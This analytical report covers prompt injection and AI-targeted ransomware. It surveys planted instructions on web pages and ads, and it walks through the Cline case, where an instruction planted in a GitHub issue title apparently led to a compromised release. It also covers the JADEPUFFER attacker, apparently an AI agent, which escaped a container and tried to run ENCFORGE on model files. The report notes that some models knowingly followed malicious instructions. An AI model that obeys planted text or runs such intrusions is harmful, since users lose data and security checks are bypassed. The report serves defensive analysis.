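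About a quarter of the raw-page trials failed with an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the low rate for raw pages is partly misleading. Small models followed 4.2% of the instructions, and commercial models with unpublished weights followed 0.6%. In six trials, a model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools in these tests, so the results measure how often a model follows the instructions, not how often an agent would cause a loss.

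Google also searched Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people checked them. In an April 2026 post, it reported mostly pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, advertising and attempts to keep AI agents away. It found a few attempts at theft or destruction, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were, so the increase could be a small number of cases.

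In December 2025, Unit 42 reported stronger signs of criminal intent in a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", which contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Scammers have an obvious motive for this, because a rejected advertisement makes no money. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such instructions had fooled an ad-checking agent in real use.

Unit 42's other examples included pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal or buy running shoes. Unit 42 rates an instruction by the harm its author seems to intend, so a hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent has obeyed it. By its count, 28.6% of the cases were attempts to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were attempts to destroy data, but it doesn't give the total number of cases.

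None of the three searches confirmed that anyone had lost money or data because of a planted instruction. However, the searches were for instructions, not victims, and they could not cover private email, where a thief could have used many of the product flaws.

Companies sometimes plant instructions too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The company had used these prompts to counter abuse. A count of planted instructions that seek data can therefore include some from established companies.

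### The altered version of Cline

The best-documented case with consequences for users involves Cline, an AI programming tool. In December 2025 its maintainers set an AI agent to sort problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent had permission to run commands. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the researcher who discovered the danger, describes how an instruction planted in a report's title could start a chain of steps that would let an outsider steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline.

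He reported this on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and tried to cancel the exposed publishing keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the key that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. Cline said it had observed no malicious behaviour, according to The Hacker News (2026). LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers may be lower, since one developer or automated system can download a package several times.

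It is less certain how the intruder got the key. adnanthekhan considers the planted instruction the most obvious route but could not confirm it. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the intruder noticed the researcher's public test before he announced the flaw, then used prompt injection. If so, this is a recorded case of prompt injection leading to unauthorised software on real users' machines. The known damage was small, but the intruder could have used the same key to deliver a password stealer.

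Attackers can also publish add-ons for agents, often called skills, which combine written instructions with small programs. People install an add-on so that the agent will follow it, so attackers don't have to disguise its instructions as data. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 it checked on ClawHub, a public collection for OpenClaw. That is a much higher rate than on the open web, but the count covers malicious add-ons of any kind, including those that trick the user into installing malware.

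### Why planted instructions are cheap

Goodfellow's team needed the model's weights to make the panda picture. Papernot's team didn't need the weights but had to train a substitute model on the target's answers. Someone planting an instruction needs only a sentence in ordinary language and a place where a model might read it. The same sentence can work on many models, and the attacker need not know which one will read it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 basic wordings account for 95% of the instructions they collected.

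The difficulty is making money from it. Suppose a criminal sends 20,000 emails containing an instruction to forward private data. If an assistant reads 10% of them, a model follows the instruction in 1% of those cases and 5% of the assistants that follow it have the necessary permissions, the expected number of leaks is

20,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1

Emailing planted instructions is so cheap that one leak might pay for the whole campaign, but 20,000 emails with a link to a fake login page might bring in several passwords, which the criminal would know how to use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that few attacks on AI in operation have been documented and that attackers prefer cheaper, more reliable methods such as phishing. The research it cites for this preference dates from 2023 and 2024 and mainly concerns attacks more sophisticated than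 planted instructions, so it is weaker evidence about them.

The expected number of leaks also rises quickly as agents get more permissions. If half of the assistants could leak data instead of one in twenty, the same emails would produce ten leaks. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated, because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers are using AI agents to lower their costs. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, which is evidence of interest but not of successful thefts.

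### How well the defences work

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such measures had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2% in its own tests. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.6% for commercial models in Khodayari's study, because Anthropic tested attacks designed to cause harm, while most of the instructions in the study were crude.

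Tests against a fixed set of attacks can also overstate how well a defence works. In October 2025 a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for the majority.

Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops a message once will probably stop an identical one. Willison's verdict is also too harsh for an assistant that can only write summaries, where a failure does very little harm, but it is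 much more reasonable for an agent that can send out a company's files.

A stricter defence separates data from instructions in the design of the system. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, uses two models. The first writes a plan from the user's request alone. The second reads outside text, such as emails, but has no tools and can't change the plan. Ordinary software records where each piece of data came from and, before each action, checks whether the agent may use it.

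With this design, the customer's planted line could still spoil the manager's summary but could not add the step of sending an email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Seven percentage points is a small loss for an agent that handles private records, though the user also has to specify which uses of data are acceptable.

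Human approval is simpler to add. After Capsule's findings, Salesforce turned on confirmation by default for agents' actions involving email. The value of approval depends on whether the person can see what they are approving. They can judge a request to send a named file to an unfamiliar address, but not a request to "continue". The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that current defences work well against planted orders, but that approval requests gave little protection in tests of a newer attack that falsifies facts the agent relies on.

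Narrow permissions limit the damage even when the model follows planted instructions. Cline's agent needed to read and reply to problem reports, but it could also run commands and change files. Without those extra permissions, a planted title might have produced a foolish reply, but the agent could not have run the outsider's program. This defence has no comparable success rate, because its benefit depends on which permissions the owner removes, not on how often the model follows planted instructions.

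Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The boiler company can still make it much less dangerous. Its email assistant could read and summarise messages but not send anything, and a separate program with no access to the mailbox could book the repair visits.

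## The first ransomware reported to target model files, July 2026

In July 2026 Michael Clark, director of threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, published two reports on an attacker he named JADEPUFFER. The attacker first destroyed databases, then returned to the same server and tried to encrypt model weights with ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that has model files on its list of targets.

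### The attack on the databases

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described the first attack on 1 July. The operator got in through Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Langflow has a feature that checks whether Python code is valid. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could submit code to this feature without a password and make the server run it. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, Langflow's developers had fixed this flaw in April 2025, so the server's owner had not installed the fix for more than a year.

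Installing version 1.3.0 is no longer enough to make Langflow safe. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added two more Langflow flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Langflow's developers fixed one in version 1.9.0 and the other in 1.9.1.

Once inside, JADEPUFFER searched the server for cryptocurrency wallets and for credentials for AI services and cloud accounts, including those of Chinese providers. It copied Langflow's own database of users and keys, then scanned the internal network for other services. One of these was a file store that still had its default password. The store held backups and machine-learning files, among other things, but Clark reports that at this stage the attacker fetched two files whose names suggested they contained credentials.

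The main target was a separate server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba program that stores settings for other software. The attacker connected to the database with an administrator's password, but Clark doesn't know where the password came from. The attacker also exploited a Nacos flaw that had been public since 2021 and created an administrator account for itself.

It then encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. After that it deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the attacker had already backed up the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

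Paying the ransom would not have restored the settings, because the attacker's program generated a random key, displayed it once and neither saved nor sent it. The Bitcoin address for payment was also doubtful, because it appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. The attack failed as extortion, but it was as bad for the owner of the databases as any other deletion.

In this first attack, the attacker got in through AI software and, if Clark is right, used an AI agent. The victim lost ordinary business data, and the attack did not involve encrypting models.

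### How much of the attack an AI carried out

Clark called the operation the first documented case of ransomware driven from end to end by a language model. His claim is plausible. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-backed group using its programming agent, Claude Code, in attacks on around thirty organisations.

The style of the code is one good piece of evidence that a language model wrote it. The attacker's commands were full of comments in ordinary English explaining what each step was for and which databases would bring the best return. People seldom annotate a command they will use only once, while language models routinely do. But a person could still have asked a chatbot for each piece and pasted it in.

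The attacker's speed is harder to explain that way. Its first attempt to log in with its new Nacos account failed. Twelve seconds later it tested a default password and a second way of setting up the account. Nineteen seconds after that, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by a method that avoided the likely error. The next login worked. A person with a chatbot might have managed this once, but Clark counted more than 600 distinct commands in a short period, and several other commands contained equally specific corrections.

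Clark also reports that the attacker read text planted on the target and acted on it in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words. An ordinary scanning program would have ignored the text. This could be his best evidence, but others can't judge it because he doesn't disclose the text or what the attacker did.

The Bitcoin address is the weakest of Clark's four grounds. A language model could have reproduced it from its training data, where it must occur very often. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and the operator might own it. Clark says he can't tell which explanation is right. If the model reproduced the address, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger.

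These observations make it likely that an AI agent carried out most of the steps, but they don't show that it worked alone. Clark says in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. "End to end" is therefore too strong, because choosing the victim is part of an attack, and somebody had also decided to attempt extortion.

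Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who worried that second-hand reports were overlooking the human operator. Clark had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but others soon used the name for the AI. Walton thought the operator looked like an amateur because they had let a model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. He also assumed that the Bitcoin address was not the operator's own. Clark had left that open, but the lost key is enough to support Walton's view.

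Walton was commenting on Clark's report and had no separate evidence about the attack. The Decoder noted that neither the victim, the police nor any other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Clark probably didn't invent the case, because he published enough technical detail for other companies to look for the same attacker in their own records. But Sysdig's commercial interest is a reason to separate what he observed from the larger claims he based on it.

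### The return with ENCFORGE

On 20 July Clark reported that JADEPUFFER had returned to the same Langflow server after the first report appeared. He identified the operator mainly by the email address in the new ransom note, which was the same as in the old one. An imitator could have copied the address from the first report, but would have gained little, since any victim who wanted to pay would have written to the original operator.

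The attacker used the same flaw to get in and again collected passwords and keys, which it tried on internal databases. This time its next step was to take over the whole machine. Langflow was running in a container, which has its own files and normally keeps a program from reaching the rest of the computer. Docker, the software that creates such containers, receives commands through a control channel, which somebody had left open to the Langflow container. Anyone who can use this channel can get around the container's limits by having Docker create a second container with access to every file on the machine.

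The attacker first tried to download ENCFORGE into the Langflow container. When the download failed, it wrote a series of scripts to escape the container, each correcting a problem in the one before. Clark counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds. The attacker sent the first one a line at a time, so that no single message would look suspicious to security software, and encoded the later ones to disguise them.

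The last script set out the whole attack. It would have Docker create a powerful new container, copy ENCFORGE from the Langflow container to the main machine and run it there in a trial mode that only searches for files. It would then run ENCFORGE again to encrypt those files, and count the files with ENCFORGE's file extension.

Sysdig had attributed an earlier container escape to an AI agent. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, described the attack, which took place on 29 May and began in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. In a later summary, Sysdig said that few human attackers get from a container to the secrets of the system that controls it, because this takes a lot of expertise. By this account, AI is making a difficult technique available to people like the careless operator Walton described.

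ENCFORGE uses the usual ransomware methods, including encrypting only part of each file and protecting the symmetric key with a built-in public key. If interrupted, it can restart without encrypting the same file twice, and it deletes itself when it finishes.

The public key is an important change. After the first attack, nobody could have decrypted the settings, including the operator. With ENCFORGE, whoever has the matching private key can recover the files, so JADEPUFFER could sell decryption to its victims for the first time.

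In the ransom note, the operator gives victims seven days to write to the email address and threatens to permanently delete their key after that. The operator names no price but promises payment instructions within 48 hours, and warns victims not to share the note because each has a unique key. Clark interprets this as a way to keep one victim's payment from helping the others.

| | First attack | Second attack |
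|---|---|---|
| Way in | Langflow flaw | The same flaw on the same server |
| Target of the encryption | Settings on a separate database server | Files on the machine that ran Langflow |
| Encryption tool | A function built into the database | ENCFORGE |
| Could the operator decrypt? | No, because the key was lost | Yes, if the operator has the private key |
| Model files among the targets | No | Yes |
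| Damage reported | 1,342 settings encrypted, several databases deleted | No figure published |

ENCFORGE uses AES in counter mode, and Clark describes a single symmetric key for each run. He doesn't say whether the program changes the starting value for each file. If it doesn't, it encrypts every file with the same stream of bits, and the boiler company could use the public copy of its base model to decrypt the same regions of its other files without paying. An operator who lost the key the first time might have made this mistake too, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

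### Whether ENCFORGE was built for AI

Clark describes ENCFORGE as designed for AI systems rather than adapted from a general program. His main evidence is its list of about 180 file extensions, 27 of which he names.

| Kind of file | Endings named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | 13 | PyTorch, SafeTensors, ONNX, GGUF |
| Vector indexes | 1 | FAISS |
| Datasets and other numerical data | 8 | Parquet, Arrow, NumPy |
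| Apple passwords, documents and programming projects | 5 | Keychain, Pages, Xcode |
| Not named | About 153 | |

The 22 AI and data formats make up about 12% of the list. Not all of them are specific to AI, since scientists and accountants also keep large tables in Parquet files, and Python programmers use pickle for many purposes. But it would be hard to explain why about half of the 22 are on the list unless whoever wrote it was interested in machine learning. The share of AI formats could be higher than 12%, because Clark doesn't print the other 153 endings, but he had good reason to name the ones that supported his argument.

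Even a few file endings can matter, because ransomware that looks only for business files would skip a SafeTensors file. ENCFORGE targets current formats, including GGUF, which people use to run language models on their own computers. On the boiler company's server, it would find the weights, the checkpoints and, if the engineers had used FAISS, the vector index.

The help text is more specific evidence. It explains how an operator can add file types to the list and gives two examples, both used in AI. One is for LoRA adapters, small files that store the changes made by fine-tuning so the company doesn't have to save a second copy of the whole model. The other is an old format for language models. The Hacker News argues that the author of a generic program would have little reason to mention either.

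That argument is good but not conclusive, because it depends on who wrote the help text. Clark compares the help text's detail with the way other AI-driven attackers document their programs. If a language model wrote ENCFORGE, the examples may partly reflect the model's familiarity with AI formats. A request for a list of all valuable file types would probably produce SafeTensors and GGUF along with Word and Excel. The program alone can't show whether the operator asked for a way to attack AI companies or asked for something broader and received a list that included AI file types.

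Other parts of ENCFORGE suggest that whoever wrote it expected to use it on office computers too. It has instructions for stopping Outlook, Word and OneNote, which would release documents open in those programs but wouldn't help it attack a model on a Linux server. The version Sysdig recovered was for Linux, yet it contains Windows functions that delete backup copies and disable recovery. The list also covers files from Apple's word processor and spreadsheet.

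Clark sees the choice of Langflow as further proof, because servers running Langflow are often connected to models and vector indexes. But JADEPUFFER had also used Langflow to reach an ordinary database. A server with a well-known flaw and stored passwords is useful to any intruder, as the cryptocurrency miners had found. Clark also does not report that the attacker looked for models before trying to fetch the ransomware.

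ENCFORGE is best described as general ransomware whose author deliberately put AI files, including models, on its list of targets. This description is narrower than Clark's claim, but the deliberate targeting is still new in the public record. Earlier ransomware such as Conti could encrypt a model only because it encrypted nearly everything.

### Whether it encrypted any models

Clark's report shows that the attacker prepared ENCFORGE and wrote a script to run it, but it is much less clear that any files were encrypted.

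The download into the Langflow container had failed, and the attacker had confirmed that the file wasn't there. Yet the final script copies ENCFORGE to the main machine from the same folder in the container. Clark doesn't explain how the program got into that folder. If it never did, there was no program to copy or run.

The download may have failed because the attacker used the wrong filename. It requested the program from its own server under a plain name, but when Sysdig's researchers looked, they found the program only under a name beginning with a dot, which hides a file from simple listings. A request for the plain name returned an error. If the server was set up the same way during the attack, the AI agent may have spent five minutes breaking out of a container without ever having the program.

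The script's last step was to count the encrypted files, but Clark doesn't publish the result. The count would have been incomplete anyway, because the script made it about ten seconds after starting the encryption. Still, a count of zero would suggest that the attack had failed, and any other count would have been the report's strongest evidence that it succeeded, so the omission casts some doubt on that claim.

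The Hacker News reported a live attempt at encryption but said that the evidence doesn't show how many model or dataset files the program encrypted, if any. It asked Sysdig for more detail about the wider campaign and about how sure the company was of the operator's identity, and had received no answer when it published.

The other evidence of damage is also thin. Clark describes one session on one server, and names no organisation that lost files. He found no sign that the attacker had copied data, and ENCFORGE has no networking code to do so. Nobody has reported a payment. Clark inferred a campaign against many machines from a label in the attacker's command, which seems to mark the machine as a target in Google's cloud. The label includes a number, so the inference is reasonable, but he reports no second machine.

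None of the common threat-intelligence tools that Sysdig consulted recognised ENCFORGE, so a company relying on such tools might have missed it. One would expect them not to recognise a program that hardly anybody had used yet.

### Whether the server was a decoy

Several details, including the planted text in the first report, make it likely that the Langflow server was a honeypot, though Sysdig never says so.

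A common way to find out whether an intruder is an AI is to plant text that an ordinary program would ignore and a language model might follow. This is prompt injection used for defence. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* describes a decoy service with built-in techniques for detecting AI agents that try to break in. The planted text doesn't prove that Sysdig was also running a decoy, because companies sometimes plant false passwords and other bait on real systems.

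Clark also writes that a file of credentials stolen from the storage system ended up "inside the jail" and that Sysdig logged it as "a captured artifact". A jail is an isolated space in which a program can run without reaching anything important. He would be unlikely to use the word for a customer's working server.

The timing is stronger evidence that the server was a decoy. According to the first report, the attacker reacted to planted text in sessions weeks apart. After Sysdig published a detailed account of the break-in, the attacker returned and got in through the same unrepaired flaw. A company that had watched an intruder steal its passwords would normally repair the flaw, change the passwords and disconnect the server, whereas someone running a decoy would leave the server open to see what the intruder did next.

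So the Langflow server was probably a decoy, though only Sysdig can confirm this. If it was, the attack with ENCFORGE should be counted among those captured in honeypots. It is good evidence that a real operator had ransomware for model files and meant to use it. It doesn't show whether a company would pay a ransom, and it may not have endangered any working models.

Clark calls the database server in the first attack a production server, meaning one in real use. He withholds the names of its databases, some of which evidently held customer records. If he is right, this was a recorded incident with a real victim. But Sysdig learned of the damage from commands it captured on the Langflow server, and the owner of the databases has not spoken publicly.

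The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If the Langflow server was a decoy, the attacker used it to destroy somebody else's data, which people who run decoys usually try to prevent. Perhaps Sysdig's restrictions failed, or perhaps the database server was also a decoy and the word "production" is wrong. Clark's reports don't give enough information to choose between these explanations.

Other companies have been more open. Sekoia, a French security company, says it ran a decoy server with Flowise, another program for building AI applications. One attacker stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. Because Sekoia disclosed that the server was a decoy, readers can tell that somebody wanted the credentials and the agent, but that no customer was harmed. This attacker's interests were closer to those of most recorded intruders on AI servers than to JADEPUFFER's.

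### How the claim grew

Some of the exaggeration began with Sysdig. Clark opens his second report by saying that training a single model costs upwards of $500,000, but further down he gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 for rebuilding one, so his opening figure starts at the top of that range. He also describes models as "wiped", although ENCFORGE encrypts them and its author at least intended to be able to decrypt them.

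Journalists then reported things the program could do as things it had done. Clark had warned that a single run would encrypt every model on the same shared storage. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, wrote that the program swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass. Help Net Security, in *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026), first wrote that the operator was "attempting" to use ENCFORGE, but later in the article reported that the attacker had succeeded in deploying it on the second attempt, although Clark had not published the result of that attempt.

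Two days after Clark's report, Antipov (2026), in *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление*, told Russian readers that companies attacked by JADEPUFFER lose months of training and $500,000 in recovery costs. No company is known to have lost either. This was an estimate of what a loss might cost, but by then it looked like a report of actual losses.

Reports of the first attack had also exaggerated its scale. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, an online catalogue, says JADEPUFFER deployed ransomware across a network, while Clark described the encryption of settings on one server. WatchGuard notes that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. It classes the malware as a wiper as well as ransomware, which fits, because the encryption key was discarded. ManageEngine's *JADEPUFFER* warns that nobody has disclosed the number of victims.

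In SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*, Diana Kelley, the head of information security at Noma Security, calls the attack an important shift in attackers' priorities. She reasons that attackers go after what a business values most, because the business will pay to recover it. She may well be right, but one operator's attempt on one server can't show that attackers in general have changed their priorities. Evidence of a wider shift would be several unconnected gangs adding model files to the lists of files they target, or victims reporting that they had lost models.

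OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, makes the strongest claims about the attack. Its summary, which is marked as AI-generated, describes JADEPUFFER as an autonomous AI agent and leaves out the person who chose the victim. It states that the attack encrypted model files and training data and caused significant financial and operational harm. It classes the case as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm is "realized, not hypothetical".

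Nothing in Clark's reports supports that sentence for ENCFORGE. He documents only the destruction of the databases in the first attack, and no one has reported that they held models. Bieringer and colleagues proposed a definition of an AI security incident that requires actual harm, and the attempt with ENCFORGE would not meet it on the published evidence.

The page has a disclaimer that the entry should not be taken as the official view of the OECD or its members. But anyone who counts the monitor's incidents without reading the entries will count this one as an attack that destroyed AI models.

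## Whether an encrypted model is worth a ransom

The Hacker News pointed out that the encrypted data is ENCFORGE's only leverage. Its operator therefore earns nothing from a victim who can recover the files another way. Whether such attacks can make money depends on how hard a model is to replace.

Clark calls a trained model "the one thing an organization can't simply restore" and says that rebuilding one takes weeks or months. Recovery from ransomware is often faster. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, 55% had fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month, although these figures include attacks that the victims stopped before any encryption. *AI Data Protection Gap*, from theCUBE Research, describes AI data as becoming companies' most valuable and least protected asset, and if that is right, a model is an excellent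 target for ransom.

But anyone with access to the weights can copy them in minutes. The boiler company's 16-gigabyte file may already be on a test machine, an engineer's laptop and the server that did the training. A server that has loaded the model may still have a working copy in memory after ransomware encrypts the file, as long as the serving program keeps running. Many companies have no weights of their own because they rent a model from a provider.

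Extra copies of a model help only if the attacker can't reach them, and software that keeps two folders identical may replace the good copy with the encrypted one.

### What it costs to rebuild a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model for business use costs $75,000 to $500,000. The estimate covers renting graphics processors for several training runs and paying engineers to plan, manage and check them. Clark treats lost training data as a further problem and does not mention lost business. He gives no breakdown of the total, no model size and no example of a company that has faced such a cost.

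The range is plausible as the cost of developing a model, but rebuilding one can be much cheaper. Clark calls the hardware cost of a single run "relatively modest" and attributes most of the expense to the experiments and labour behind a good result. A company that has lost its weights but kept its notes knows which data and settings worked, so it needn't repeat the failed experiments. Suppose a model cost $200,000 to develop, with ten runs at $5,000 each and $150,000 of engineers' time. Repeating the successful run and spending $20,000 on checks would cost $25,000.

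Clark's figures are per model, but multiplying them by the number of models will often exaggerate the loss, because several versions may share the same base, training data and engineering work. If the versions are LoRA adapters, each may also be small enough to email.

Clark is inconsistent about whether backups can restore an encrypted model. He writes that encrypted models "cannot be restored after they are wiped", then explains that a backup would return the company to an earlier version. He also recommends offline snapshots, which would be pointless if nobody could restore a model. In his conclusion, he says only that encrypted models "often cannot" be restored.

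This last version is more defensible. A copy of the weights restores the model as it was at the time of the copy, so the company loses only later work. Clark warns that this work could still amount to weeks or months of training and data preparation. But a finished model doesn't normally change while it answers questions. If the boiler company fine-tuned its assistant in March and copied the weights the same day, that copy would still be complete in July.

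### When paying would save money

A simple formula shows how a backup lowers the cost of refusing to pay. Suppose a company has n encrypted models, each of which would cost r to rebuild from scratch. Let f be the share of the work done since the last clean copy, and therefore lost, with f equal to 1 if there is no copy. Refusing to pay then costs n · f · r.

If the company pays P, there is a probability q that it gets the files back. Otherwise it has to redo the work anyway, so the expected cost of paying is P + (1 − q) · n · f · r. Paying is cheaper if

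P < q · n · f · r

With four models, a rebuilding cost of $200,000 each, a 70% chance that payment works and no backup, the limit is

0.7 × 4 × 1 × 200,000 = $560,000

If the company has clean copies that hold 90% of the work, f falls to 0.1 and the limit falls to $56,000. With the lower rebuilding cost of $25,000 per model, the limits would be $70,000 without copies and $7,000 with them.

Downtime can raise the limit. Suppose the company loses $2,000 a day without its models, rebuilding takes 60 days and a working key would bring them back in ten. If the company starts rebuilding at once, in case the key fails, paying has a 70% chance of saving 50 days:

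0.7 × 50 × 2,000 = $70,000

A company with a copy could run the older version the same day, so paying would save it no downtime.

Losing the training data raises the limit further. If all four models depend on a dataset that would cost $300,000 to reconstruct, a 70% chance of recovering it is worth $210,000.

| Clean copies the company has | Most it should pay |
|---|---|
| None | $840,000 |
| Training data only | $630,000 |
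| Weights only, holding 90% of the work | $266,000 |
| Training data and weights holding 90% of the work | $56,000 |

For comparison, the average ransom demand in the third quarter of 2026 was $602,400, according to the research firm Comparitech, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). On these assumptions, paying that amount would save money only for a company without a copy of its weights. But attackers seem to adjust their demands to the victim. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue below $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Those demands were also not specifically for AI models.

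The chance that payment works, q, is the hardest number to estimate. It was zero in JADEPUFFER's first attack, because nobody had kept the key, but it may be higher than 70% for an established gang. In Sophos' survey, only 2% of the organisations whose data attackers had encrypted got none of it back, but many had backups, and the survey does not give the share of files that a payment recovered.

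A buyer can at least test a decryption key immediately, as Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) notes. But attackers with a good record can still be unreliable. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, describes a January 2020 case in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). It involved Dharma, a ransomware program with a fairly reliable record. The attackers vanished for several weeks during negotiations and later said their team had been ill with a virus.

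Attackers can also demand more money after they are paid. In ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), a Coveware specialist mentions a victim who had to pay eight times. P should therefore include any later payments the company expects to make. The formula leaves out the cost of closing the security hole because the company has to close it whether or not it pays.

### Three possible victims

A company that rents a model has no weights to lose, so n is zero. Ransomware on its machines could still encrypt its documents and its vector index. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that 64% of organisations using AI have vector databases connected to company data. There appears to be no public figure for how many hold weights.

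A vector index is cheap to replace if the documents survive. Converting a million passages of 500 tokens each into vectors, at 10 cents per million tokens, would cost $50. Losing the documents too would be a much bigger problem, but ransomware has always caused that kind of loss.

Some companies that fine-tune public models have much more to lose than others. If the boiler company could rebuild its one model for $10,000, it should pay at most $7,000 even without a backup, before counting downtime. It could download the base model again and have it answer from the manuals and price lists while the engineers repeated the fine-tuning. Losing the repair tickets would be worse, because the company needs them for training and for its daily business.

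A small medical company whose only product is a model trained on scans would be a better target. Specialists may have labelled those scans by hand over several years, and the company would lose sales every day it was without the model. If it kept its only copies of the scans and the weights on one server, it would be close to the top row of the table.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models from scratch, have the most expensive weights. If rebuilding a model cost $100 million and no copy survived, a ransom of up to $70 million would be worth paying under the formula. But a developer with millions of users has to put the weights on many machines, often in several data centres. An attacker would have to encrypt all of these copies as well as the backups.

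An unfinished model is more exposed because no public service is running it yet. If the developer had spent $60 million on 100 days of training and ransomware encrypted every checkpoint, the limit would be $42 million. One clean checkpoint from the previous day would reduce the loss to about 1% of the work and the limit to $420,000.

Frontier developers publish little about how they back up their weights, so outsiders can't tell how likely such a loss is. They also have a reason to keep few copies, since a thief could steal any of them. A threat to publish stolen weights may work better against these companies than encryption.

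The best targets for encryption are therefore probably companies in the middle, with costly fine-tuned models and too few staff to maintain backups. An attacker would struggle to recognise one from outside, because even if a server looks neglected, the company may keep an offline copy of its model.

### How often victims pay

There appear to be no public figures on how often companies pay to recover encrypted models. For ransomware in general, the figures vary depending on which victims are counted.

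| Source | Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | Year before early 2026 | 48% |
| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in general | 2025 | About 28% |
| Veeam | Coveware's cases of all kinds | Second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Veeam | Coveware's cases of theft without encryption | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |

Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, has recorded a steep fall in the payment rate. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's rates as 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, while Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) gives 28% for 2025. Coveware's rate has also fallen, from 28% in early 2024. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that it rose slightly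 in the third quarter of 2026 but stayed near its historic low.

Sophos' 48% is the closest comparison for a company with an encrypted model, because everyone in that group had lost access to data. Coveware's figures include many cases in which thieves only copied files, and its owner, Veeam, says the figures come from casework, not a representative sample. Sophos and Veeam both sell products that help with ransomware. We can't tell from any of these figures whether a company that had lost only a model would pay as readily as one that had lost its accounts.

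In Sophos' survey, 66% of the organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover it. Since 98% got at least some data back, at least 16% must have both used backups and paid, perhaps because their backups were incomplete or too slow to restore. Having some kind of backup therefore doesn't always remove the reason to pay.

Coveware expects some gangs to go back to disrupting victims' operations, because demands based on stolen data have become a less dependable way to get paid. That could make encrypting models more attractive, but only where the victim has no usable copy.

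### How companies back up AI files

The most relevant figures come from a survey by theCUBE Research, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), in which only 11% of respondents backed up more than 75% of their AI data and 54% backed up less than 40%. These figures support the view that companies protect AI poorly, but they don't show what share of models have no backup. theCUBE Research's description of AI data includes model outputs and continuous data streams as well as weights and training sets. A company could back up every model it owned but not its large logs of old answers, and still be among the 54%.

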